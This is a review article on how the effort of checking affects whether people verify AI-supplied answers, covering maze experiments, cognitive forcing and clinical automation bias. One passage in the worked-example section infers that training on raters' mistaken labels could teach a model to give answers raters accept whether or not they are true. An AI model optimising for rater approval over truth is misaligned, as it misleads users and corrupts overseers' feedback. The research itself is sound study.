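# Verification cost and whether people check an AI-supplied answer

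## What it means to check an AI answer, and how it is measured

AI systems such as chatbots and the summaries at the top of search results sometimes give wrong answers, and these often read as smoothly as correct ones. Anyone who receives an AI answer has to decide how much work to put into checking it before using it. Research on that decision grew out of studies of automation and of how people take advice from one another, and it now spans psychology, medicine and interface design.

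In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer is Colombia, but some participants saw a chatbot that answered Venezuela. Accepting that answer took a few seconds of reading and meant getting the question wrong. Checking it meant opening a page of Google results, following the chatbot's links or asking a second chatbot, and then reading enough to decide which answer was right. This could be slow, because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from the misleading ones most common in search results. Participants could also ignore the chatbot and work the question out alone, but those who didn't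 already know the answer would have to compare plant counts country by country.

### Terms

Checking is any act meant to find out whether a supplied answer is right, such as opening a source, searching or reworking the problem. Verification cost is the time and mental effort this takes. It depends on what comes with the answer as well as on the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that names Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted text. A reader can check that answer in seconds, but would have to search for a source if the AI gave only the name.

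The highlighted sentence is an explanation, a term that covers anything shown with an AI's answer to support it, including reasons, evidence and the steps taken. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use the word more narrowly for the supporting details that a language model gives alongside its answer, and treat clickable sources separately. They point out that these details support the answer but may not describe how the model reached it. Much of the older research on "explainable AI" studied how models reach their answers, so two studies of explanations may have tested quite different things.

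Overreliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and it is usually measured by the share of wrong answers that people accept. A person who accepts eight of ten wrong answers has an overreliance rate of 80%. Underreliance is rejecting an AI's answer when it is right, and it is measured by the share of right answers that people reject. Both terms refer to behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust is separate, since a person short of time may use an answer from a system they do not much trust.

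Complementary performance occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A weak decision-maker who simply copies a strong AI will improve a great deal but won't achieve complementary performance, because the pair does no better than the AI does alone.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments in this field follow a design that psychologists first used to study advice between people. A "judge" has to answer a question, receives a suggestion from an "advisor", and decides what to do with it. In the AI version, the advisor is a machine, and the researcher plants errors in its advice to know in advance which suggestions are wrong.

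In the maze experiments of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) measured overreliance as the share of wrong AI suggestions that participants accepted. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The researchers had fixed its suggestions beforehand. Participants practised first alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no such feedback in the test that followed. Those who worked on easy and medium mazes saw thirty in the test, and the AI named the wrong exit for six of them, scattered at random.

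The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80% because people working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot tests. Had the AI been much better than the participants, copying it would have been a good strategy, and the researchers could have learned little from a high rate of acceptance. Because there were four exits to choose from, a participant who guessed blindly would match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time. An overreliance figure of 25% could therefore arise without any deference to the AI. On a yes-or-no question the equivalent figure is 50%, which leaves much less room to see an effect.

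Planted errors can have a large effect on professionals as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. However, the suggestions may have been wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate from a working product, and the figures show only how doctors respond under those conditions to advice they believe comes from an AI.

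Such limits are common in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Seven used simulated systems, and 20 recruited lay people, often for tasks unrelated to their work.

The same review found that 20 of the 22 studies asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Otherwise, if a participant in the biodiversity question already believed the answer was Venezuela and the chatbot agreed, a simple count would record overreliance, even though the chatbot may have changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis list the eight combinations that are possible when the participant's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong. In four of them, either the participant's first answer or the AI's answer is right, but not both. Newer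 measures use only these four to calculate how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

Asking for a first answer, however, is also a proposed remedy for overreliance. In this approach, known as judgment first, the user commits to an answer, sees the AI's, and can then revise. An experiment built this way may therefore understate how readily people accept an answer that appears at once, as a chatbot's normally does. The maze study and the biodiversity study both showed participants the AI's answer from the start, so their results are closer to ordinary use, but they did not measure what each person would have answered unaided.

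Longer texts need a different measure, because a reader can accept one claim and reject the next. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured how much plausible misinformation, deliberately inserted into a language model's responses, shaped the final submissions of participants who also had a search engine.

### Checking, detecting and being right

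A person can check an answer and miss the error, or find the error and still fail to produce the right answer. Studies often measure only one of these stages but draw conclusions about the others. The maze experiments mainly measured overreliance. Tracing a path by eye leaves no record, so Vasconcelos and colleagues had to infer from people's answers how far they had engaged with the task. Browser logs record that someone opened a page, but not what that person took from it.

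Studies that record checking and accuracy separately find a weaker link between them than one might expect. Yazan and colleagues logged the pages that participants visited and found that the number of ordinary websites a person opened did not predict whether their final answer was right. Visits to other AI tools did, but the benefit was clear only on questions the chatbot had answered correctly. This suggests that consulting a second AI helped people confirm right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

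Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, four of them wrong. Participants clicked a link on 55.7% of questions without a display of the model's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, and on 31.8% with it. Accuracy barely changed, from 65.7% to 64.6%. Either participants had not been catching many errors through the extra clicks, or the uncertainty display made up for the reduced checking; the experiment does not settle which. One participant reported verifying carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right, the score expected from guessing between two options.

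*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people follow wrong automated advice even after opening information that was sufficient to show it was wrong. It also cites research in which people who verified more made fewer of these errors, which suggests that checking can help. But checking can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people more likely to believe the false stories.

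A user who detects a wrong AI answer must still find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, so neither accepts a wrong answer from it. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery accepts its answer on the 10% of images where it is correct and gets 80% of the remaining 90% right, for a total of 82%. The same calculation gives Blake 55%. Overreliance is zero for both, but their accuracy differs by 27 points. This gap can't occur on a yes-or-no question, because rejecting the wrong option means choosing the right one. Experiments with two options therefore overstate how much detecting errors helps when the user has to come up with a replacement.

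### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and is right on 80. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The user rejects the other six wrong answers and corrects four of them. The designers then change the interface to make the user more careful. Assume that, both before and after the change, a user who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one.

| | Before the change | After the change |
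|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 4 of 6 rejected | 7 of 10 rejected |
| Overreliance | 70% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 80 | 75 |

If a study reported only overreliance, the change would look like a success. The user now accepts fewer of the AI's errors and corrects a slightly larger share of the ones they reject, but ends up with five more wrong answers than before. The final score is the AI's 80, minus the right answers the user discards, plus the wrong ones the user corrects. Before the change, that is 80 − 4 + 4 = 80, and afterwards it is 80 − 12 + 7 = 75.

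Overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right ones they reject. Comparing the two percentages directly is misleading because the groups differ greatly in size. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, each percentage point of underreliance loses 0.8 of a correct answer, while each point cut from overreliance gains at most 0.2. To produce more correct answers overall, a new design must therefore cut overreliance by more than four points for every point of underreliance it adds, and by even more if users can't correct every wrong answer they reject. The required cut grows as the AI becomes more accurate.

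Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. A user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also score 80, with overreliance of 100%. The more discerning user in the first column scored no higher, and neither column shows complementary performance.

The distinction also matters for training AI systems. As Kim and colleagues note, developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to give the kind of answer people rate highly. If the user in the example is a rater who marks every accepted answer as correct and every rejected one as incorrect, 18 of the 100 labels are wrong before the change, because 14 errors are marked correct and four right answers are marked incorrect. Afterwards 22 are wrong, because ten errors are still marked correct and 12 right answers are marked incorrect. Training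 on enough labels that mark errors as correct could teach a model to give answers that raters accept, whether or not they are true. This is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result, but it fits earlier work cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which raters often preferred confident-sounding answers regardless of whether they were correct.

### Four views of why answers go unchecked

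Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check when it is worth the effort, so easier checks and higher rewards should both reduce overreliance. Advocates of cognitive forcing believe that people accept answers on quick intuition and must be made to think first, for example by adding a delay or requiring an initial judgment. Fok and Weld argue that most AI answers are not easy to check, because the explanations that come with them seldom let a reader verify the answer. Leaving an answer unchecked may also often be reasonable, especially when the AI is right more often than the user and checking would be more trouble than the occasional mistake.

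## The view that people check when checking is worth the effort

When people decide whether to check an AI's answer, they may be weighing the work of checking against the risk of being wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in 2023, in response to earlier experiments on AI explanations. Researchers had expected people to catch more of an AI's errors if it explained its answers, but explanations had mostly left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Some researchers blamed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Others thought that simply seeing an explanation makes people trust an AI more. In both accounts, overreliance is nearly a fixed habit of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues objected that people often override machines. For example, people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, and they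 correct a voice assistant that has misunderstood them.

### Weighing effort against reward

The framework comes from behavioural economics. A person who receives an AI's suggestion can either rely on it or engage with the task, by solving the problem alone or by verifying the suggestion, with the help of an explanation if there is one. Engaging takes time and mental effort but makes a right answer more likely, along with any reward that depends on it, such as money or professional standing. Relying takes almost no effort, but the person then repeats every error the AI makes. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people choose the strategy with the higher "subjective utility", which depends on the benefits and drawbacks they perceive. People need not weigh these consciously, and they can also settle somewhere between the two strategies.

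The paper contains no equation for this choice, but a simple one shows how it works. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *q* the accuracy a person reaches by engaging, *B* the reward for a right answer, and *c* the effort of engaging, expressed in money. Engaging is worthwhile when

(*q* − *a*) × *B* > *c*.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a careful check always leads to the right answer. Checking then raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points. If a right answer earns 50 cents, that gain is worth ten cents, and if it earns one cent, the gain is worth a fifth of a cent. Someone who puts the effort of a check at five cents would check in the first case but not in the second. An explanation that cut the effort to a tenth of a cent would make checking worthwhile in both. In practice, people have to guess how often the AI is right and how often a check leads to the right answer.

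An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes engaging with the task much easier. It saves little effort when the task is already easy, and none when the task is hard but the explanation is equally hard to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments had mostly tested these two situations. In one of their examples, an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in prose that takes about as much effort to read as the passage. In another, the AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists an estimate for each ingredient, but judging the individual ingredients is no easier than judging the whole meal.

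Five predictions follow from this view. Explanations should reduce overreliance more as tasks get harder. Overreliance should fall as explanations become easier to follow and as the reward for a right answer rises. People should value an explanation more when the task is harder and when the explanation is easier to follow.

### Mazes with and without a path

Mazes suited the test because the researchers could vary the effort of solving a maze separately from the effort of checking an answer. Solving a large maze requires exploring dead ends, but someone checking a path that is already drawn only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

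The easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Six crowdworkers tried them unaided beforehand. The researchers kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and dropped any medium or hard maze that all six solved. In the experiments, every participant saw the AI's suggested exit, and some also saw an explanation. The simplest explanation highlighted the AI's path on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path ran through a wall. Participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes of work, with no bonus for accuracy in the first three studies. To limit the influence of trust, the researchers gave the AI no name and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

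The five studies had 731 participants. The first had 340, of whom half saw only the suggested exit and half also saw the highlighted path. Within each half, 85 people worked on easy and medium mazes, and the other 85 worked on hard ones. The hard mazes took so long that the researchers halved the number of them. The second and third studies reused data from the first and added people who saw other kinds of explanation. The fourth and fifth used only new participants.

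The estimates in the table are differences in overreliance with 95% credible intervals, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't name the scale, but it is evidently log-odds. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) analysed the same mazes explicitly on that scale in an earlier workshop paper, *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, and got almost the same result for the hard ones, 1.68 against 1.74. The odds of accepting a wrong answer are the number of acceptances for each rejection. The last column converts each difference in log-odds into a ratio between two such odds.

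| More overreliance expected with | Less overreliance expected with | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, no path | Easy maze, no path | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| Easy maze, no path | Easy maze, highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Medium maze, no path | Medium maze, highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Hard maze, no path | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
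| Medium maze, written path | Medium maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Hard maze, written path | Hard maze, highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Hard maze, no path | Hard maze, path that stops at the wall | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 28 |
| Hard maze, 1-cent bonus | Hard maze, 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| Hard maze with bonuses, no path | Hard maze with bonuses, highlighted path | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 12 |

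The coefficients in the 2022 paper imply that, for a typical participant on a typical hard maze, overreliance was roughly 67% without the path and 27% with it. These are model estimates, and the raw averages across all participants would probably be somewhat closer to 50%. Even so, the effect is large. In an exploratory analysis, the path also raised the share of hard mazes that people got right, so they were not just rejecting one wrong exit and choosing another.

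On easy mazes the path made no detectable difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted this and count it as support, since a path saves little effort when the maze is easy. But the test was weak, because the same conversion puts overreliance on easy mazes at well under 1% even without a path, which left almost nothing for an explanation to reduce. The interval is also wide enough to include a path that cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit almost ninefold, or one that raised them fivefold. They present the result as a replication of the earlier null findings, but in those experiments people accepted many wrong answers with or without explanations, while on the easy mazes they accepted hardly any.

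Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the path would also reduce overreliance on medium mazes, but the interval includes zero, so the prediction was not supported. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much effort. Yet without a path, overreliance rose from almost nothing on easy mazes to roughly 20% on medium ones by the same conversion, and they attribute that rise to the greater effort of engaging. If that effort was enough to make people give up on checking, a path that removed most of it should have helped. The estimate is in the predicted direction, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect. The broader problem is that nobody measured how much effort a maze took, so "not hard enough" can explain any failed prediction after the fact.

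The researchers also expected the path's effect to vary with Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On hard mazes they found no such interaction (0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49). In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, however, the gap between people with and without a path shrank as Need for Cognition rose. That would fit the framework, since people who enjoy thinking should find checking less of a burden, but the result needs a separate test.

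### Easier and harder explanations

In the second study, another 170 people saw the AI's path as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, left, up, right"). The list gave the same path as the highlighted line, but readers had to trace each step on the grid to use it. Overreliance was higher with the written path than with the highlighted one on both medium and hard mazes. Compared with no explanation, the written path made no detectable difference to overreliance at any difficulty. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting, because the written path should then have raised overreliance.

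The comparison is flawed because participants were not randomly assigned to an explanation. The researchers recruited the whole written group later and compared it with the highlighted group from the first study. Both groups came from the same online platform under the same entry rules, so a large pre-existing difference between them is unlikely but possible.

The third study tested how far overreliance could fall on hard mazes if the AI's mistake was very easy to see. Sixteen people saw a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall, and another 15 saw a path that turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong exit, so overreliance was 0%. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI once they know it is wrong.

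Fifteen people are too few to establish a rate of zero. Even if 18% of all people would accept at least one wrong exit under these conditions, a random group of 15 would contain no such person about one time in twenty. The statistical model also could not reliably estimate the difference between the blue path and no path. Its estimate is 41.7, with an interval from 5.1 to 153.8, because the log-odds of an event that never happens are infinitely negative. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not register its hypotheses in advance.

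The blue path may not have tested whether people check. Blue appeared only when the AI was wrong, so feedback during practice could have taught participants to reject any blue path without examining the wall. To build such a signal into a real system, a designer would have to know which answers were wrong, and could then correct them before anyone saw them.

### Bonuses for right answers

The fourth study varied the reward. All 114 participants worked on hard mazes, half of them with a highlighted path. Each person earned one cent per correct maze for half of the session and 50 cents for the other half, in random order. The odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents. At that ratio, a person who accepted half of all wrong exits for one cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents.

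This study also provides the strongest evidence about explanations. It again compared showing a highlighted path with showing none, this time with new participants who had money at stake, and found a larger effect than before.

The size of the bonus effect may be specific to the design. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid everyone at both rates because people judge a sum of money against a reference point, and someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may find one cent hardly worth the trouble. The effect might have been smaller if each person had seen only one rate. The researchers also analysed the bonus and the path in separate models, so they don't report whether money helped more when a check was easy. The study used only one puzzle, so how strongly rewards act elsewhere is a question for later incentive experiments.

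### What an easier check is worth to people

The final study measured how much pay people would give up for an easier check. It adapted cognitive effort discounting, a method that Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) developed in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* to put a price on mental effort. Their participants practised a memory task in which they saw a series of letters and had to say whether each matched the letter a set number of places earlier. The task is easy when that letter is the previous one and hard when it is four places back. Participants then chose between repeating a hard version for $2 and the easiest version for less, starting at $1. After each choice, the researchers raised or lowered the smaller offer in ever smaller steps until they found the amount at which the person liked both options equally. On average, younger adults gave up $1.02 of the $2 to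 avoid the four-back version, and older adults gave up $1.60.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had 76 people choose between a maze with only a suggested exit, for 100 credits, and a maze that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The offer for the maze with the explanation started at 50 credits, and each person made five choices. The value of the explanation was 100 minus the final offer. On medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one (interval 9.5 to 27.8). Based on the coefficients in the 2022 paper, they gave up about 25 credits for the highlighted path and 7 for the written one. A hundred credits on a medium maze were worth ten cents, so people gave up about two and a half cents for the highlighted path. They gave up 17.0 credits more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one (5.2 to 28.7).

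Both results fit the framework. Vasconcelos and colleagues also conclude that people are "making a strategic decision" to overrely, but their study can't show this. Participants seem to have earned credits only for correct answers, so a highlighted path that improved their accuracy would have been worth paying for even if it saved them no effort. Someone who accepted every suggestion would be right 80% of the time and earn an average of 80 credits per maze. If the path let them be right every time, they would earn the same amount with an offer of 80 credits per correct answer. In this extreme case, accuracy alone would explain 20 of the 25 credits. Westbrook and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by paying people for keeping up their effort, whatever their score. They showed that people valued harder versions of the task less, even after adjusting for performance.

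The credits also don't correspond to overreliance as closely as the framework requires. People gave up a good deal of pay for a highlighted path on medium mazes, yet the first study found no clear reduction in overreliance on those mazes. People may want an explanation without using it to catch errors.

The measurement also has problems. Vasconcelos and colleagues' printed rule for adjusting the offers does not match the search they describe. The offer should fall whenever someone picks the easier option, but under the printed rule it rises after two such choices in a row. If the software followed that rule, a person who always chose the explanation would have ended with an offer of about 33 credits, when the true answer was close to zero. This may just be a misprint. The method also depends on people wanting to avoid effort, and some do not. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference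 for higher task load* found that people who enjoy thinking tend to prefer more demanding tasks.

### More checking, or better detection?

The maze studies recorded only people's answers, so they don't show why the highlighted path reduced overreliance. It may have led more people to examine the maze. It could equally have helped people who would have examined it anyway, because a line running through a wall is far easier to notice than a mistake in a route they have to work out themselves.

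In hard mazes, the path could have helped people spot errors when they looked closely, or it could have led them to look closely more often. Suppose that people reject a wrong exit only if they look closely and then spot the problem. They rejected about 33% of wrong exits without the path and 73% with it. If they looked closely 80% of the time in both groups, the path raised the share of close looks in which they spotted the error from 41% to 91%. If they instead spotted the error in 90% of close looks in both groups, the path raised the share of mazes they looked at closely from 37% to 81%. Only the second explanation supports the claim that people check more when checking takes less effort.

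The results for the written path do not show whether people ignored the list of directions because following it was tedious, or followed it and lost their place. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants afterwards how they had used the AI. The possible answers included having looked at the suggestion and then verified it, and having always accepted it. The paper includes the question but does not report the results.

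The bonus study comes closest to an answer. A bonus doesn't change what is on the screen, so it can't make an error easier to see. If people accepted fewer wrong exits for a 50-cent bonus than for a one-cent bonus, they must have looked more often or more carefully. This is good evidence that people put more effort into checking when the reward is larger, but it doesn't show whether they check more when checking is easier, which is the part of the framework that matters most to anyone designing explanations.

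The difference matters to designers because participants could hardly avoid seeing the highlighted path, which lay on top of the maze, while a chatbot's sources are usually behind links. If easier checks lead more people to check, a shorter and clearer source should attract readers who would otherwise have skipped it. If easier checks only improve detection, that source will help only the people who click.

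People can also check an answer and still rely on the AI. Yazan and colleagues found that 87% of their participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but many still relied on the chatbot indirectly. Some treated a single agreeing source as proof, and some who trusted chatbots highly asked the same chatbot to confirm its answer.

Language model users' accounts of their own habits partly support the framework. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Their reasons included how much was at stake, which fits the framework. But several said they check only when an answer seems strange or unclear, and that they judge this by gut feeling. In terms of the equation above, they start by guessing *a*, the chance that the AI is right. When a wrong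 answer reads well, their guess will be close to 100%, and checking will seem pointless however little effort it takes. The mazes could not show this, because the suggested exits all look much the same.

Maze participants also worked alone, so their results don't show how people influence one another's checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which users are influenced by whether others verify. Making verification easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance, because the simulated users still copied one another's unchecked use. Letting users see others verify did reduce it. The simulation involved no real people, and its results depend on how strongly its designers made users copy each other.

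### A wall in every wrong path

A path drawn through a maze is an unusually good explanation because a path to the wrong exit must cross a wall, so a reader who finds no crossing knows the exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such "perfect" explanations so that poor ones would not confuse the results, and they acknowledge that real AI systems do not supply them. Their studies therefore show what people do when anyone who looks can see every error, but not what people do with a wrong answer and a plausible argument for it. Many explanations don't make errors this easy to see. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, for example, explanations based on the features behind a prediction increased overreliance.

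Helena Vasconcelos conceded much of this in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). She said that AI developers have few techniques for producing explanations that are much easier to verify than the task is to do, and added, "Maybe we need to build some." She also thought that cash bonuses might not work outside the laboratory, and treated them as a stand-in for other rewards, such as making a task more interesting.

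Even a perfect explanation only partly made up for a harder task. By the conversion used above, people shown a highlighted path on hard mazes still accepted about 27% of wrong exits, compared with almost none on easy mazes with no path. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that AI systems will tend to take on harder tasks as they improve, and that explanations can help more on those tasks. But harder tasks also give people more reason to accept answers unchecked.

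The paper lists other limits. Its participants were online workers solving a low-stakes puzzle, and some enjoyed it, which is itself a reason to engage. Nobody used the AI for weeks or months. Many tasks that people now give to AI have no single right answer. Professionals may also weigh costs and benefits differently. The paper cites a study in which clinicians said they had no time to examine explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. That request fits the framework, because such evidence helps a doctor judge the AI's accuracy once instead of checking it for every patient.

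The researchers also report that, in pilot studies, the results were affected by small interface details such as a progress bar, the number of questions, a name for the AI and feedback on answers. They chose the most neutral version of each. If such details can affect overreliance, the effect sizes in the table may not carry over to products with features such as a progress bar or an AI with a name and personality.

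### The reply to earlier null results

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the framework to explain why other researchers found no benefit from explanations. Bansal and colleagues had tested explanations on two kinds of task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the first, judging whether a review was positive or negative, was too easy for an explanation to save any effort. For the second, answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, they think the explanations were too complicated. They also point to an experiment on open-ended questions in which some explanations helped people detect errors, and suggest that the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful.

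This account is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a conjecture. It has the same weakness as the account of the medium mazes. None of the three accounts is based on a measurement of how much effort the task or the AI's explanation required, so each relies on a judgment made after the result was known. A stronger test would measure how long people take to solve a problem alone and how long they take to check an explanation, then use the difference to predict where explanations will help.

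Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version five, and the explanation highlighted the passage that contained the AI's answer. These studies deserve weight because the task is much closer than a maze to checking a chatbot's answer against a source. In their 2022 paper, the researchers report that none of the hypotheses was approaching statistical significance and that they stopped both studies early. They did not publish the figures.

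The researchers' explanation is that five paragraphs were not much harder than one, because people could skim for key words. Some evidence supports this. Of the participants who saw the long text without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. The researchers also say they made a conceptual error: they first assumed that an explanation adds effort to an easy task, and later decided that it only fails to reduce the effort. They revised the framework and changed the task after their first attempts failed, and no published study has repeated the success with mazes in the Wikipedia task. Still, both Wikipedia studies were small and ended early, so they do not show that highlighted sources are useless.

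Cognitive forcing challenges this view in a different way, because it reduces overreliance without making answers easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), attribute its effect to a shift from habit to deliberate thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues answer that a delay or an extra step adds time or effort to relying on the AI, which makes engaging with the task more worthwhile by comparison. A later result is harder for the view to explain. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, with a suggested solution and either a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. A full explanation leaves the reader less to work out, so if the effort of checking were all that mattered, removing part of the explanation should not have helped.

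## The view that people must be made to think before they accept

The cost-benefit view assumes that people who see an AI's answer choose whether to check it, even if they do so quickly and without noticing. Advocates of cognitive forcing doubt that people usually make this choice. They think people accept a plausible answer by default, and that making it easier to check will help little unless something interrupts them first. Buçinca and colleagues set out this view in 2021 and tested it with photographs of meals.

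### Fast and slow thinking

The view draws on dual-process theory, a model of reasoning that grew out of work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. System 1 thinking is fast, automatic and intuitive, and relies on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. System 2 thinking is slow, deliberate and effortful. People make most daily decisions with System 1, usually with good results, and much of an expert's skill is recognising familiar patterns quickly. Errors arise when a shortcut produces a wrong answer and nothing prompts the person to think again.

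Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is, and follow or ignore it on that basis. Designers of explainable AI tend to assume that users read each explanation and judge whether its reasoning holds up, but the researchers think this unlikely because it takes effort that people prefer to avoid. On this account, an explanation can influence people who never read it closely, because reasons and figures beside an answer make the system look capable.

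If explanations work this way, they should make people accept more of an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that earlier experiments found this pattern when people and AI were about equally accurate, even with explanations written by humans. But their own maze studies did not fit the pattern, since people overrelied on the AI about as much with a written path as without one.

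Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, extend dual-process theory to generative AI. They treat the AI as a "System 3" that reasons outside the brain and can either support a person's own thinking or replace it. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. Their account goes further than Buçinca and colleagues' because in it the AI's answer can override intuition as well as deliberation. However, a person can adopt an answer with little scrutiny out of habit or because they judge the AI to be usually right, so surrender alone does not show that acceptance is a default.

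### Where cognitive forcing came from

Cognitive forcing began in medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that errors of thinking underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them. He proposed that doctors learn to monitor their own reasoning and apply rules that stop a likely error. Some rules apply to any decision, and others target a known pitfall in a particular kind of case.

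*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes measures that vary widely in how strongly they constrain clinicians. A hospital can make one fatal mistake impossible by removing concentrated potassium solutions from its wards. A doctor can follow a rule, such as excluding the worst possible diagnosis before settling on another, or looking for evidence against a first impression. Medicine took checklists from aviation, and surgical teams use planned time-outs to make themselves pause. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and some clinicians ask colleagues to hold back a diagnosis until they have formed their own impression. This is close to judgment first, but Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published examples.

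Buçinca and colleagues distinguish forcing functions, which act at the moment of decision, from education, such as teaching doctors about bias to improve their later decisions. They cite research in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than education did. The medical evidence as a whole is less encouraging. Croskerry and colleagues report large benefits from checklists, including fewer deaths after surgery, but these came from making sure that staff carried out known safety steps, not from helping them catch mistakes in their own reasoning. They also cite research in which reflecting on a first diagnosis helped doctors with difficult cases, but *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found no such benefit. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results from training in forcing strategies.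 Mental health professionals made fewer errors after training in cognitive errors and how to counter them, but medical students did not.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested something closer to what an AI interface might do. Doctors and a few medical students worked through ten short cases designed to mislead them. For each case, half of them had to complete an on-screen checklist before they could go on, answering whether they were sure, what might be missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The 37 people with the checklist averaged 2.8 correct cases, against 3.1 for the 37 without it. The trial was much smaller than planned, because about three-quarters of the volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, so a modest benefit remains possible.

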